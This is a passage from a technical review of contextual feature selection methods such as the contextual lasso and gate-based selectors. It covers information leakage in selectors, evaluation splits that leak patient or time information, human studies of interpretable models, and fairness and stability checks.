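| L2X | about 58% | 3 seconds |
| INVASE | about 51% | 79 minutes |

INVASE came very close to the predicted half. It found 83% to 90% of the relevant features in these datasets. Marking the switch correctly would have raised this share to more than 99%, so leakage explains almost all of its misses. Hide&Seek found the switch more than 99% of the time even when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9.

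Hide&Seek did worse on real features. When the features were columns from a credit card dataset and the outcomes were simulated, 28% to 39% of the features it selected in the switch settings were irrelevant. It also uses a cut-off of 0.5 to decide which features count as selected, so a feature with a gate of 0.4 is left off the list but still contributes a little to the prediction.

Ellinson and colleagues say that leakage would be impossible in an ideal version with on/off gates and replacement values drawn to fit the kept ones. That holds if the choice of features doesn't depend on their values, but the selector looks at the values to choose. Suppose two independent features are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the selector keeps one of them, choosing a 1 whenever there is one. Cases where both are −1 make up a quarter of the data but only an eighth of what the predictor receives.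 The kept values are no longer typical, and a predictor can learn from that. In the simulations, most of the leakage comes from fixed gaps, which random replacement values remove.

A stricter design limits the selector's input. Vandenhirtz and Vogt describe a 2024 method by Oosterhuis and colleagues that picks features one at a time and bases each choice only on the features already picked. The selected features therefore contain all the information used to select them.

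### What a selector that sees only the context can leak

The same principle applies to contextual selection, with z as the information available from the start. The set of open gates is a function of z, so it gives the predictor no information about y beyond what z provides, though it can still reveal z's own effect on y.

Suppose flats in the centre cost 30 more than flats elsewhere, and half of all flats are central. The number of rooms averages 3, with a variance of 0.25, and has no effect on price. A linear model with gates and one fixed intercept can give rooms a coefficient of 10 and open their gate only in the centre. This adds 30 to the predicted price of an average central flat and reduces the mean squared error due to location from 225 to 12.5. A reader would wrongly conclude that each room adds 10 to the price in the centre.

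Centring each feature so that it averages zero across rooms in every context prevents this in a linear model, but not in a neural predictor, which can distinguish the contexts by which inputs are zero.

Sristi and colleagues designed c-STG for contexts that don't predict the outcome on their own. Their experiment with rotated digits fits this well, because the angle of an image alone gives no information about whether it shows a 4 or a 9. Location does affect house prices, however, and their predictor receives only the gated features, not the longitude and latitude. The model can represent general price differences between districts only through the gates and weights, so their map of the subway's effect may partly show which districts are expensive.

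The remedy is to let the prediction depend directly on z. A linear model needs an unpenalized, context-dependent intercept β₀(z), and a neural predictor needs z as an input. Keeping the gate of an irrelevant feature open then increases the penalty without improving the predictions.

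## Measuring accuracy against the number of features

Every method described so far has a setting that trades accuracy for shorter lists of features, such as the budget of the contextual lasso or the penalty for each open gate. A result like "relative loss 0.36 with three features" is one point on that trade-off. The same method might do nearly as well with two features at another setting, and a method that looks worse at its chosen setting might be more accurate with three. A fair comparison therefore needs a curve of accuracy against the number of features for each method.

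### Drawing the curve

1. Split the data into training, validation and test parts, so that the test cases differ from the training cases in the way that future cases will.
2. Fit the model at many values of the penalty, from no penalty to one that removes every feature.
3. Compute the validation loss and the features per prediction of each fit.
4. Find the lowest validation loss and its standard error. Among the fits within one standard error of it, choose the one with the fewest features per prediction.
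5. Plot test loss against features per prediction for all the fits, and mark the chosen one.

Step 4 has to use the validation data. Choosing a fit on the test data makes the reported test loss too low, because the chosen fit did well on those cases partly by luck.

Here is an invented sweep:

| Features per prediction | 14.0 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.393 | 0.390 | 0.395 | 0.405 | 0.440 | 0.610 |

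The best fit uses 8.4 features. If its standard error is 0.018, the one-standard-error rule allows any loss up to 0.408 and picks the sparsest model within that limit, which uses 3.2 features. Thompson and colleagues instead kept the fit with the lowest validation loss, so the rule would have given them the same number of features or fewer.

The standard error needs some care. With independent cases it is the standard deviation of the individual losses divided by the square root of the number of cases. With repeated measurements, the analyst should first average the losses within each patient or site and then compute the standard error across those averages. Many papers instead repeat a random split ten times and compute the standard error across the ten scores. That figure is too small, as Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*,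 explain, because the training sets overlap and the scores are not independent. They use a standard correction, which takes the variance of the average score to be

s² (1/J + n_test/n_train)

where s² is the variance of the J scores. With ten splits that put 60% of the data in training and 20% in the test set, the bracket is 0.43 instead of 0.1, so the standard error about doubles.

Shrinkage can distort the curve. In the two-context example with unlimited data, the contextual lasso uses two features at every budget above 0 and up to 2, while its mean squared error falls from 2.25 to 0.25 as the budget grows, so the plot shows a vertical line at two features. The analyst should keep the lowest loss at each feature count and include relaxed fits. Otherwise, a method that chose the right features can look bad only because it shrank their coefficients.

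### Counts to report beside the average

Sristi and colleagues simulated an outcome that depends on two features in one context and on four other features in the second. If the contexts are equally common, a correct model uses an average of three features per prediction. Its largest active set has four features, it uses six across both contexts, and it needs one contextual variable. The largest active set matters to anyone who has to read the model in every context. The contextual variables must be known before a reader can get any coefficients. For a method such as INVASE, whose selector takes the whole case as input, that means every variable.

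The contextual lasso's model of the house in Mons used an average of 2.8 sensor and weather readings per prediction, but it often used none at night and used the most around lunch and dinner. If it used none at all between 10 pm and 6 am, the average over the other sixteen hours would be 4.2. However, all seven contextual features came from one time stamp, so the time stamp alone was enough to find the right coefficients.

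### The contextual lasso on simulated data

In their 2023 simulations, Thompson and colleagues gave each explanatory feature a sphere in the space of contexts. The feature's coefficient was largest at the centre, fell to half that size at the edge, and was zero outside. They chose the spheres so that each feature had a nonzero coefficient in 5% to 15% of contexts. Neighbouring explanatory features had a correlation of 0.5. The signal had a variance of 5 and the noise a variance of 1, so the lowest achievable relative loss was 1/6, or about 0.17.

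The experiment had three versions, with 10 explanatory and 2 contextual features, 50 and 2, or 50 and 5. Training sets ranged from 100 to 100,000 rows, with validation and test sets of the same size, and each result is an average over ten datasets. With few rows, the contextual lasso predicted about as well as most of its competitors. It outperformed them as the data grew, and with enough rows it selected only the relevant features, about 10% of the explanatory features per prediction. The dense contextual linear model predicted almost as well on large samples but used every feature. An ordinary neural network came close only at the largest sample sizes. LLSPIN was the second-best selector with 10 explanatory features but a mediocre predictor, probably because it ignores the distinction between explanatory and contextual features and cannot change the value of a coefficient that it keeps.

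Another experiment used 1,000 explanatory features, 990 of which were irrelevant in every context. The contextual lasso stayed highly competitive even with fewer rows than features, and its feature selection became nearly perfect on large samples. In experiments with a yes-or-no outcome and up to 50 features, no method other than the contextual lasso ever recovered the active sets accurately.

These simulations show that the training procedure works, even though a nonconvex fit could easily have failed. They are weaker evidence about real data, because the simulated outcomes come from exactly the kind of model that the contextual lasso fits. The plain contextual lasso did have one disadvantage, since it can only change coefficients gradually and the true coefficients jump to zero at the edge of each sphere. The ordinary lasso did better when context had no influence, as described earlier.

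### Three real datasets

For the real data, Thompson and colleagues repeated a random split ten times. They put 60% of the rows in training and 20% in each of the other parts for the energy and news data, and drew sets of 15,000 sales for Beijing. Each cell gives the relative loss and then the number of explanatory features per prediction:

| Method | Energy use, 25 features | Beijing prices, 5 features | News popularity, 51 features |
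|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.690 with 11.6 | 0.892 with 5.0 | 0.914 with 22.4 |
| Neural network | 0.433 with 25.0 | 0.515 with 5.0 | 0.903 with 51.0 |
| Dense contextual linear model | 0.387 with 25.0 | 0.505 with 5.0 | 0.906 with 51.0 |
| Lassonet | 0.423 with 25.0 | 0.521 with 5.0 | 0.894 with 50.7 |
| LLSPIN | 0.639 with 24.5 | 0.729 with 4.5 | 0.923 with 51.0 |
| Contextual lasso | 0.356 with 2.8 | 0.498 with 2.9 | 0.906 with 12.6 |

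The contextual lasso's most impressive result was on the energy data, where it had about half the loss of the ordinary lasso with a quarter of the features. The lasso's formula was even longer than its feature count in the table, which leaves out the seven time variables. The contextual lasso also beat its own dense version, so dropping features improved its predictions. Making the lassonet equally sparse by hand made its performance much worse.

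For Beijing, the three best methods are within 0.02 of one another. The contextual lasso uses 2.9 features instead of 5, a modest reduction because the list was already short.

On the news data, the contextual lasso matched the dense model and beat the ordinary lasso by only 0.008 in relative loss, so its advantage is that it uses fewer features for each channel. This helps an editor who runs one channel. Someone who reviews the whole site would have to read seven models, with roughly 88 coefficients in total, and would be better off with the lasso's 22. The relative logistic loss is about 0.9, so none of the models is much better than giving every article the same probability of being popular.

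The published standard errors are 0.002 to 0.004 for most of these figures. The correction for overlapping splits suggests doubling them for the energy and news data. The energy result still holds after doubling, but the 0.008 difference on the news data is then small enough that it could be partly due to chance.

A curve should also show what a strong black box achieves. Besides the boosted trees suggested earlier, the candidates now include tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on many tables. Given a new table, they use its labelled rows to predict the labels of other rows without further training. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) uses one called TabICLv2 to build a linear rule for each case. The method first fits one sparse linear model to the foundation model's predictions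 on the whole table. For a new case, it finds the training rows that the foundation model represents most similarly, fits a second sparse linear model to the first model's remaining errors on those rows, and adds the two sets of coefficients.

Over 386 classification tests, this rule trailed TabICLv2 by 1.1 percentage points and beat CatBoost's boosted trees in 266 of them. So a linear formula for each prediction can now come close to the best black boxes on many tables. But the method doesn't divide the variables into x and z, and the foundation model uses every column to decide which rows are similar. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that the coefficients don't explain that choice. By the counts above, their method uses all the variables as context, and the sum of two sparse models can include more features than either model alone.

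### What the gate tests add

Sristi and colleagues compared their gates with the contextual lasso on five datasets. The results below come from the 2024 version of their paper. R² is the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains, or about 1 minus the relative loss. The number after each score is the average count of selected features.

| Data and score | Lasso with context | Contextual lasso | Gates | Weighted gates |
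|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two features, accuracy | 50.1%, 21.5 | 50.6%, 4.6 | 100%, 3.0 | 100%, 3.0 |
| Clipped sum of two features, R² | 0.31, 14.6 | 0.73, 2.8 | 0.87, 2.0 | 0.996, 2.0 |
| Rotated digits, 4 or 9, accuracy | 83.9%, 628 | 97.2%, 358 | 98.7%, 247 | 98.7%, 217 |
| Heart disease, accuracy | 83.7%, 16.9 | 83.2%, 11.8 | 87.6%, 9.7 | 89.2%, 6.5 |
| Beijing prices, R² | 0.23, 10.0 | 0.46, 5.4 | 0.40, 2.7 | 0.53, 4.4 |

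In the first row, there are 20 features that are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the outcome is x₁x₂, x₂x₃ or x₃x₄ depending on the context. No linear model in these features can do better than guessing. In the first context, the least-squares coefficient of x₁ is the average of x₁ · x₁x₂. Since x₁² = 1, this is the average of x₂, which is zero. The coefficients of the other features are also zero. A linear model would need the 190 pairwise products as columns. The gates reached 100% because they fed the selected features to a neural network that can multiply them.

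In the second row, the outcome is a weighted sum of two features, with negative sums set to zero. The context determines which two features are used and their weights. For a normally distributed sum with mean zero, the best linear prediction of the clipped value explains 73% of its variance. The contextual lasso's R² was 0.7316, almost at that limit, so its coefficients must have been almost exactly right in each context. The rest of the gap comes from the clipping. The gate models ended in the same clipping function used to generate the data, an advantage that an analyst with real data wouldn't have.

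The same difference affects the digits and heart data. In both, the gates selected inputs for a neural network, so a reader learns which features the network used but gets no coefficients for them. Of the five rows, only the housing row compares two linear models.

Two other details weaken these comparisons. For heart disease, the reported accuracy is a five-fold cross-validation score, and Sristi and colleagues also chose their settings by cross-validated performance, from a grid of 49 combinations of penalty and learning rate. If the same folds served both purposes, the scores are somewhat too high. The contextual lasso's score also varied by about 5 points, nearly as much as the 6 points that separate it from the weighted gates. On the digits, global gates that also received the angle of rotation got 98.3% with 149 pixels, fewer than any contextual method used. (The aim there was partly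 to show which pixels matter at each angle, which a single set of pixels can't do.)

Sristi and colleagues also compared the methods at a fixed number of features, which is closer to a full curve of accuracy against feature count. At five features on the Beijing data, the weighted gates had an R² of 0.5308, the contextual lasso 0.4535 and the plain gates 0.3970. The fixed number for each dataset was the weighted gates' average rounded up (4.36 became 5, 6.50 became 7, and 217.02 became 218), so the other methods were tested at a count that suited the weighted gates. This made little difference to the contextual lasso on the housing data, where its R² fell by less than 0.01 when it went from 5.43 features to 5. They drew a full curve only for the digits, from 10 to 50 pixels, and it doesn't include the contextual lasso. The gates beat global gates at every count on that curve.

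In the two-context simulation, the contextual lasso kept 23 stray features in each context and the gates kept none. This illustrates why a curve of accuracy against the number of features is better than a single fit. If the stray coefficients were 0.02 each, they would add only 0.009 to a mean squared error of about 0.25, so an analyst who picks the lowest validation loss can easily choose such a model. The one-standard-error rule would usually choose a model with fewer features, and a relaxed fit would then restore the size of the remaining coefficients. The simulation doesn't show how much of the problem would be left after those two steps.

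### Why the two Beijing results can't be compared

The two papers' results are not directly comparable, because they appear to predict different outcomes and use different features. Thompson and colleagues report a relative loss of 0.498 for the contextual lasso, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.50, when predicting the price per square metre from five explanatory features. Sristi and colleagues report an R² of 0.53 for the weighted gates, but they describe their outcome as the price of the house and used at least eight features, including whether there is a subway nearby.

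With longitude and latitude as ordinary features, the lasso had a relative loss of 0.892 in the first paper and about 0.77 in the second. One method can't change that much between two versions of the same task, so the tasks differ, and some of the difference in the other results must also come from the data. The papers also count features differently. Adding location raised the lasso's count from 8 to 10 in the gate paper, so that paper counts contextual features when a model uses them as ordinary ones, whereas Thompson and colleagues count only explanatory features.

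Only the gate paper compares the methods like for like. In its test, the weighted gates were more accurate than the contextual lasso and used fewer features, while the plain gates used fewer features but were less accurate. In both this test and the earlier one, the researchers had developed one of the methods they compared. A neutral test would run both methods on the same columns, outcome and data splits, and plot accuracy against the number of features for each.

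### Recordings of one patient on both sides of the split

The lowest loss that Thompson and colleagues reported on real data came from the Parkinson's recordings, where the grouped version of their method chose among 16 voice measurements:

| Method | Relative loss | Voice measurements per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.885 | 3.1 |
| Group lasso on curved effects | 0.710 | 4.2 |
| Neural network | 0.367 | 16.0 |
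| Lassonet | 0.263 | 15.5 |
| Contextual group lasso | 0.113 | 1.6 |

As mentioned earlier, this experiment split recordings rather than patients at random and used age and sex as the context. A typical patient has about 140 recordings, so about 84 of them were in the training data and 28 in the test data. *Uncertainty-aware personalized estimation of Parkinson's disease severity from longitudinal speech* (Shahriar, 2026) reports that there are only 28 men and 14 women, with an average age of 64 and a standard deviation of 9 years. Only a few patients therefore share any one combination of age and sex.

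Knowing which patient an outcome belongs to is almost enough to predict it. Clinicians scored each patient only at the start, after three months and after six months, so the 5,875 outcomes come from about 126 assessments, with the values in between interpolated. A context-dependent intercept could learn one typical score for each combination of age and sex. The short list of voice measurements is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. Fitting the intercept β₀(z) without any voice measurements would show how much of the accuracy it accounts for.

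Datta and Miranda Soberanis tested simpler models on the same recordings, with all of a patient's recordings in either the training set or the test set. They used an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, with the voice measurements, age and sex as features. When they split recordings at random, its R² was 0.105. That is a relative loss of about 0.895, close to the lasso's 0.885 in the table, so the two experiments are comparable. When they kept patients separate, its R² fell to −0.037. Its average error across several such partitions was 9.12 points on the clinical scale, compared with 8.91 for always predicting the average of the training patients. A random forest did much worse, with an R² of −0.483.

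The random forest's result is the most useful one for judging the contextual lasso. A flexible model is better at memorising patients, and what it memorises is useless or harmful when predicting for a new patient. The contextual lasso feeds age and sex into a flexible network, so it could plausibly have the same problem. The audit didn't include it, so its loss on new patients could be anywhere from fairly low to above 1.

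Other 2026 results on these data conflict. Essam, Balat and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive regression model for Parkinson's disease diagnosis from speech signals*, report an R² of 0.997 on a test set. They write that no patient was in both the training and test sets, but later describe the same evaluation as recording-level. When they used more features and left out one patient at a time, the average error was 9.12 points, again no better than predicting the mean. Shahriar reports an R² of 0.99 for the motor part of the score on patients he says were absent from training, which is very hard to reconcile with the audit. The audit is the safer guide for now because it changed only the split.

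To settle the question for new patients, someone would have to refit the contextual lasso with whole patients held out, for instance 8 of the 42 at a time, and also split the data by patient when choosing the penalty. The comparison should include the training average and the intercept-only model. Several different partitions are necessary with so few patients. However, Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that shuffling the rows before calling GroupKFold, a grouped splitter in the Python library scikit-learn, gave the same partition all ten times, so the repeats added no information.

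Holding out patients isn't always right, though. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argue in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* that the test data should relate to the training data in the same way that patients in the clinic will. If a clinic wants to follow patients whose earlier scores it already has, the right test is to train on each patient's first months and predict the later ones. It is then legitimate for the model to recognise the patient, but it should beat a baseline that repeats the patient's last known score.

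### Energy readings from the same hour

The energy data have a similar problem with time. The sensors recorded every ten minutes, so the 19,375 readings cover about four and a half months. With 60% of the readings in training, 84% of the test readings have a training reading from ten minutes earlier or later, and 97% have one within twenty minutes.

The context makes this worse. Month, day of the week and hour form roughly 750 combinations over that period, and each has about 26 readings from only about four different days. If the household ran the oven at six in the evening on two Tuesdays in a month, the network can learn this from the training readings and use it to predict the test readings from the same evenings. The loss could then be low even if the network has learned nothing that would help on a Tuesday in the following month.

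The size of this effect on the Mons data is unknown, but a test on another kind of data suggests that it can change which method performs best. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models (2026)* compared six models on once-per-second readings from a Canadian ship, using random and chronological splits. The ranking of the two families of models reversed under the chronological split. Under random splits, training and test scores were close for every model, so comparing them, a usual check for overfitting, did not reveal the problem. Under the chronological split, the tree ensembles' test scores fell far below their training scores.

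An analyst could test whether the model can forecast the house's energy use by training on the first three and a half months and testing on the last month. The software paper *bioLeak (2026)* recommends leaving a gap between the two periods in some settings, and a day or more seems sensible here. It would be fairer to drop the month variables from z in this test, because their values in the last month do not appear in the training data. The analyst could test whether the model describes ordinary days within the period by holding out whole days or weeks scattered through it. The lasso and the neural network would need to be tested in the same ways, since their losses of 0.690 and 0.433 also come from random splits.

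The gap between the contextual lasso and the ordinary lasso is large enough that some of it may well remain if the models cannot memorise particular evenings. The 0.03 gap between the sparse and dense contextual models is more doubtful, although memorisation should help the dense model at least as much as the sparse one.

The Beijing data have a milder version of the problem. Flats in one building share nearly the same longitude and latitude, and some will land on both sides of a random split. *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models (2026)* describes a related effect, in which variables that never change let a model identify the county. For an agent who values flats in neighbourhoods with many past sales, the model should use nearby sales, and testing on the most recent sales would be enough. For a district with few or no sales, the right test is to hold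 out whole districts. The paper identifies no comparable groups in the news data, but an editor has to predict how articles will do before publication, so the test set should be the latest articles.

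## What people can do with a short list of features

Cutting the features per prediction from twelve to three is worth some loss of accuracy only if it helps people do something better, such as predict the model's output, rely on it when it is right, or notice when it is badly wrong. In experiments so far, models with fewer features have clearly helped people only with predicting the output.

### Pricing apartments with a visible or hidden model

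Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some had a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others had one with eight. Half of each group saw the coefficients and half saw only the predictions. The two-feature model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000, which was short enough to remember.

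All participants saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each, and the same predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, so any difference between the groups came from how the model looked. After some training, participants in the first two experiments guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new apartments, saw the model's actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

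The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overpriced them. For a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, it predicted $1,516,000.

The next table gives effect sizes in standard deviations, roughly converted from the published test statistics. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Effect | New York prices (1,250 people) | Typical US prices (750) | Own estimate first (1,000) | No guessing step (800) |
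|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two visible features made the model's prediction easier to guess than the other versions did | 0.9 | 1.0 | not measured | not measured |
| People followed two visible features and eight hidden ones to different degrees | below 0.1 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 | not measured |
| Visible coefficients made people correct the three-bathroom error less | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Showing people the model's coefficients helped them guess its prediction only when there were two coefficients. People who saw all eight guessed worse than the other three groups, including those who saw none.

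Making the model short and visible did not lead people to follow it more closely, although their estimates would have improved if they had. On ordinary apartments, people with any model made better estimates than people without one, but worse estimates than the model itself. In the first experiment, people who saw two coefficients reported slightly more confidence in the predictions (0.25 points on a five-point scale), but their own estimates were no closer to those predictions.

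Most troubling, when the model made a large mistake, people who saw its coefficients moved less far from the inflated price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout, and that guessing the model's high price anchored their own estimates. The gap disappeared when people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. In the fourth experiment, a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms made people correct the model more, and the remaining gap between those who saw the coefficients and those who didn't was no longer significant.

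Someone who deploys a contextual model can use both remedies. The warning should cover unusual contexts as well as unusual features, because a neural coefficient function will produce a plausible short list of features even for a context absent from its training data.

These participants were members of the public pricing apartments, so doctors or loan officers might behave differently. The two-feature model may also have looked too crude to trust, since people could see six facts that it didn't use.

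### What slows readers down

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, measured how much longer people take to use more complex explanations. They recruited 600 people for six experiments, and 70 to 88 people in each passed the practice questions. Participants read if-then rules about an alien's tastes or medicines, then checked whether a recommendation followed from the rules. The rules were about aliens so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge.

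| Change to the explanation | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 s | +3.3 s |
| One more term in a rule's output | +1.3 s | +1.7 s |
| One more new concept | +8.4 s | +4.6 s |
| Writing a concept out where it applies, instead of defining it on its own line | −15.3 s | −11.8 s |
| One more line that repeats the same condition | +2.4 s | +2.1 s |

Going from two lines to ten would add 26 to 30 seconds to each check. After correction for the 30 tests in the study, the effect of longer outputs could be due to chance, as could the effect of repetition for medicines. Accuracy changed little, probably because participants were told to put accuracy before speed.

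The exact times in seconds won't carry over to tables of coefficients, but the extra time readers need for new concepts is relevant to contextual models. If a table is labeled "evening model" and "evening" is defined elsewhere, the reader has to look it up. A table with "6 pm to 10 pm" printed beside the coefficients would probably be quicker to use.

### Studies from 2024 to 2026

Recent studies have found that people like shorter explanations, but there is less evidence on whether people make better decisions with them. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), 36 respondents found simplified financial rules easier, and the format they preferred for practical use depended on their profession, but the study did not observe their decisions. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who could see how a model of bicycle demand worked made smaller errors on average, but the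 difference was not significant (p = 0.090). *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Ramaswamy and colleagues on explanations of image classifiers, in which the largest share of participants preferred fewer than 16 concepts and accuracy was highest with at most eight.

Three studies come closer to a model that changes with context. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested a model of bicycle rentals that shows the effect of the hour with one curve for working days and another for days off. The comparison model showed one average curve plus heatmaps for pairs of features. When asked how the prediction changes with the hour, 25 people got 54% of the answers right with the separate curves and 34% with the heatmaps.

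The 54% and 34% are averages over two questions. People scored 68% against 56% on one and 40% against 12% on the other. Even with the curves, they got almost half the answers wrong. They always saw the curves first, after five practice questions on the same kind of plot, so practice may explain part of the gap.

*Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) explains house prices with four features whose weights change at 2,500 square feet of living area. It compares two formats: separate tables for small and large houses, and a base table plus differences, such as $95,000 per thousand square feet and an extra $120,000 in large houses. Used on its own to predict prices, the base table plus differences, which resembles the data shared lasso, had an average error of $139,800, compared with $138,100 for separate tables and $145,100 for a single model.

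In interviews with 14 students, most preferred weights that change, and several found it unrealistic for a bathroom to add the same amount to every house. One student preferred fixed weights because they were closer to how people think. The students also found the base-plus-differences format easier to remember than separate tables. These are opinions from a small group whom the researchers guided through the task.

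In both of these studies, the features stayed the same and only their effects changed. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) let the list change, using image classifiers that pick a few concepts for each picture, such as the colour of a bird's bill. Fifty people each saw the concepts for 30 pictures and judged whether the classifier had been right.

Average trust in a model correlated strongly with the share of listed concepts that were in the picture (0.94) and more weakly with how short the list was (0.63, p = 0.09). Its correlation with the model's accuracy was negative but not significant (−0.47, p = 0.24). The p-values imply that each correlation used only eight models. People may therefore trust a tailored list because its items look right, even if the model isn't more accurate. The experiment did not test whether people could predict what the classifier would do or which concepts it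 would pick next.

### What a changing list asks of the reader

People can learn a short model that stays fixed. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed that people who had seen the two coefficients gave price estimates close to the model's prediction before seeing it, apparently because they had learned the coefficients from earlier apartments. This learning could mislead people when the model is contextual. In the two-context example, knowing the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ doesn't help when z changes and the prediction depends on x₃ and x₄.

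The reader of a contextual model has to learn several lists of features and the rule for choosing among them. They also have to remember that a feature missing from the list in one context may matter in another. No experiment described here has measured how hard this is.

Such an experiment could reuse the 2018 design. Suppose a contextual model of apartment prices has three contexts, with three active features in each and seven across all contexts. The same model can be displayed in four ways, so the predictions are identical by construction:

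| Version | What the participant sees |
|---|---|
| Short list | The three active features for this apartment |
| Full list | All seven features, with zeros printed |
| Side by side | All seven features in all three contexts, with the relevant column marked |
| Hidden | The prediction only |

A fifth group would use an ordinary lasso with three fixed features, on apartments for which its rounded predictions match those of the contextual model. Comparing this group with the short-list group would isolate the cost of a list that changes. Each participant would do five tasks:

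1. Guess the model's prediction, both in a familiar context and just after the context switches.
2. Name the features that count in a given context, with no model on display.
3. Decide whether the predicted price would rise or fall if the same apartment were in another district.
4. Estimate the true price where the model has wrongly dropped a feature.
5. Explain the gap between the predictions for two apartments.

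The drop in performance just after a switch is the most important measurement. Testing whether people can guess the model's predictions isn't enough on its own, because they can guess well by learning an association without grasping the rule, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out. Answers to the second and third tasks should be scored against the model's actual coefficients in each context. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) scores understanding in a similar way. It also uses a model trained on incomplete data to test whether people notice weak spots, a method that would suit the fourth task too.

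Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups with 80% probability takes about 400 people per group, or 2,000 for all five groups. Detecting a difference of 0.35 would take about 130 per group.

### A list for one case or one list for everybody

A seller deciding whether to renovate needs only the features that matter at their address, because the other features have coefficients of zero there. An auditor needs the full list, because a feature that matters in only one district could be the one that breaks a rule. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly note that a regulator asking why someone was refused a loan, a data scientist debugging the model and a manager using it may each need something different.

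Seeing a model's coefficients helps with debugging, even if it distracts people who are pricing an apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed how heavily their model weighted bathrooms and used this to design apartments that it would misprice. An auditor of a contextual model would have to repeat that search for errors in every context.

People who compare two decisions also need the common list. For cases A and B, each feature contributes this much to the gap between the predictions:

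βⱼ(z_A) x_Aⱼ − βⱼ(z_B) x_Bⱼ = βⱼ(z_A)(x_Aⱼ − x_Bⱼ) + (βⱼ(z_A) − βⱼ(z_B)) x_Bⱼ

The first term on the right comes from differences between the two cases, and the last term from differences between their models. Suppose two loan applicants, A and B, both have an income score of 2, and income has a coefficient of 1 in A's context and 0 in B's. Income then puts A ahead by 2 points although their incomes are equal. B's short list doesn't include income, so B can't learn from it that income contributed to the gap. The last term is always zero when the coefficients are fixed.

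When there are three or four contexts, printing them all side by side with their features serves both kinds of reader. This isn't possible when the context z is a satellite image.

### Judging people on different criteria

Many people think that two applicants for the same loan should face the same criteria, but a lender using a contextual model can refuse one because of debts and ignore the other's debts. That objection holds however accurate the model is. It is strongest when z describes the person, because applicants can't change their age, for example, to get a more favourable list.

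A contextual model can also hide a forbidden criterion. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention that policy makers may demand transparency to ensure that court decisions don't depend on race or its proxies. If the contextual features z include race, or a postcode that stands in for it, it never appears in the list of explanatory features, but it helps determine which of those features the model uses. An auditor therefore has to examine the contextual features and the rule that uses them, as well as the coefficients.

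A single fixed model can treat a minority much worse than the majority. Suppose that 90% of people belong to a group in which y = x₁, and 10% to a group in which y = x₂, with independent standardised features and no noise. The best fixed linear model is 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂. Its mean squared error is 0.02 for the majority and 1.62 for the minority, which is worse for the minority than using no features and always predicting the average, which would give them an error of 1. A lasso with a penalty of 0.1 per unit of coefficient drops x₂, the only feature that matters for the minority, and scores everyone on x₁.

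Few patients would object if the pulse oximeter described earlier used a different formula for them, as long as its readings were better. Loan applicants may object, because they compete or at least compare themselves with one another, and a different formula can look like a different standard.

The reply is a better argument for changing the coefficients between groups than for changing the list of features. In the example, a model that shows everyone both x₁ and x₂, and lets the weights change with the group, also has no error. Each reader has one more feature to read, and all applicants see the same criteria, though this won't satisfy anyone who objects to unequal weights.

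Neither version guarantees that a small group will be served well, since its list is based on fewer cases and is therefore less reliable. The fixed model in the example has an overall error of only 0.18, but a low overall error can hide a larger error in a small group, so the test loss needs to be reported for each group separately.

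## Checking that the selected features can be trusted

A contextual model can predict well even if it selects some of its features by chance. When two sets of features predict about equally well, the network's starting weights or a few unusual cases can determine which set the model selects. Refitting the model many times shows how often the selection changes, and the refits are also useful for most of the later checks.

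### Refit the model and count

1. Pick the contexts that readers care about, for example twenty combinations of hour and day.
2. Refit the model on the same data with about 20 new random seeds, then on about 50 resampled datasets.
3. In each context, record the share of refits in which each feature is active.

Every refit has to choose its own penalty, because the choice of penalty is a source of variation. Tibshirani's lasso kept three of the eight measurements in the prostate data. *More powerful post-selection inference, with application to the Lasso* (2018) chose the penalty by ten-fold cross-validation and kept seven of the eight. With repeated measurements, the analyst should resample whole patients or days instead of single rows. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) resamples weekly counts from many sites in a similar way, drawing blocks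 of consecutive weeks and keeping all the sites for each week together.

Here are invented results for a house like the one in Mons, as shares of 50 resampled refits:

| Feature | 3 am | 8 am | 7 pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen humidity | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Living-room temperature | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Hall temperature | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Wind speed | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

Kitchen humidity passes the check in both the morning and the evening. Wind speed at 8 am fails because the model probably wouldn't select it again if refit on another sample. If refits on the same data also disagree, the problem is in the training, and the analyst can try more starting points and keep the fit with the lowest validation loss. If only the resampled refits disagree, there is too little data to determine which features to select.

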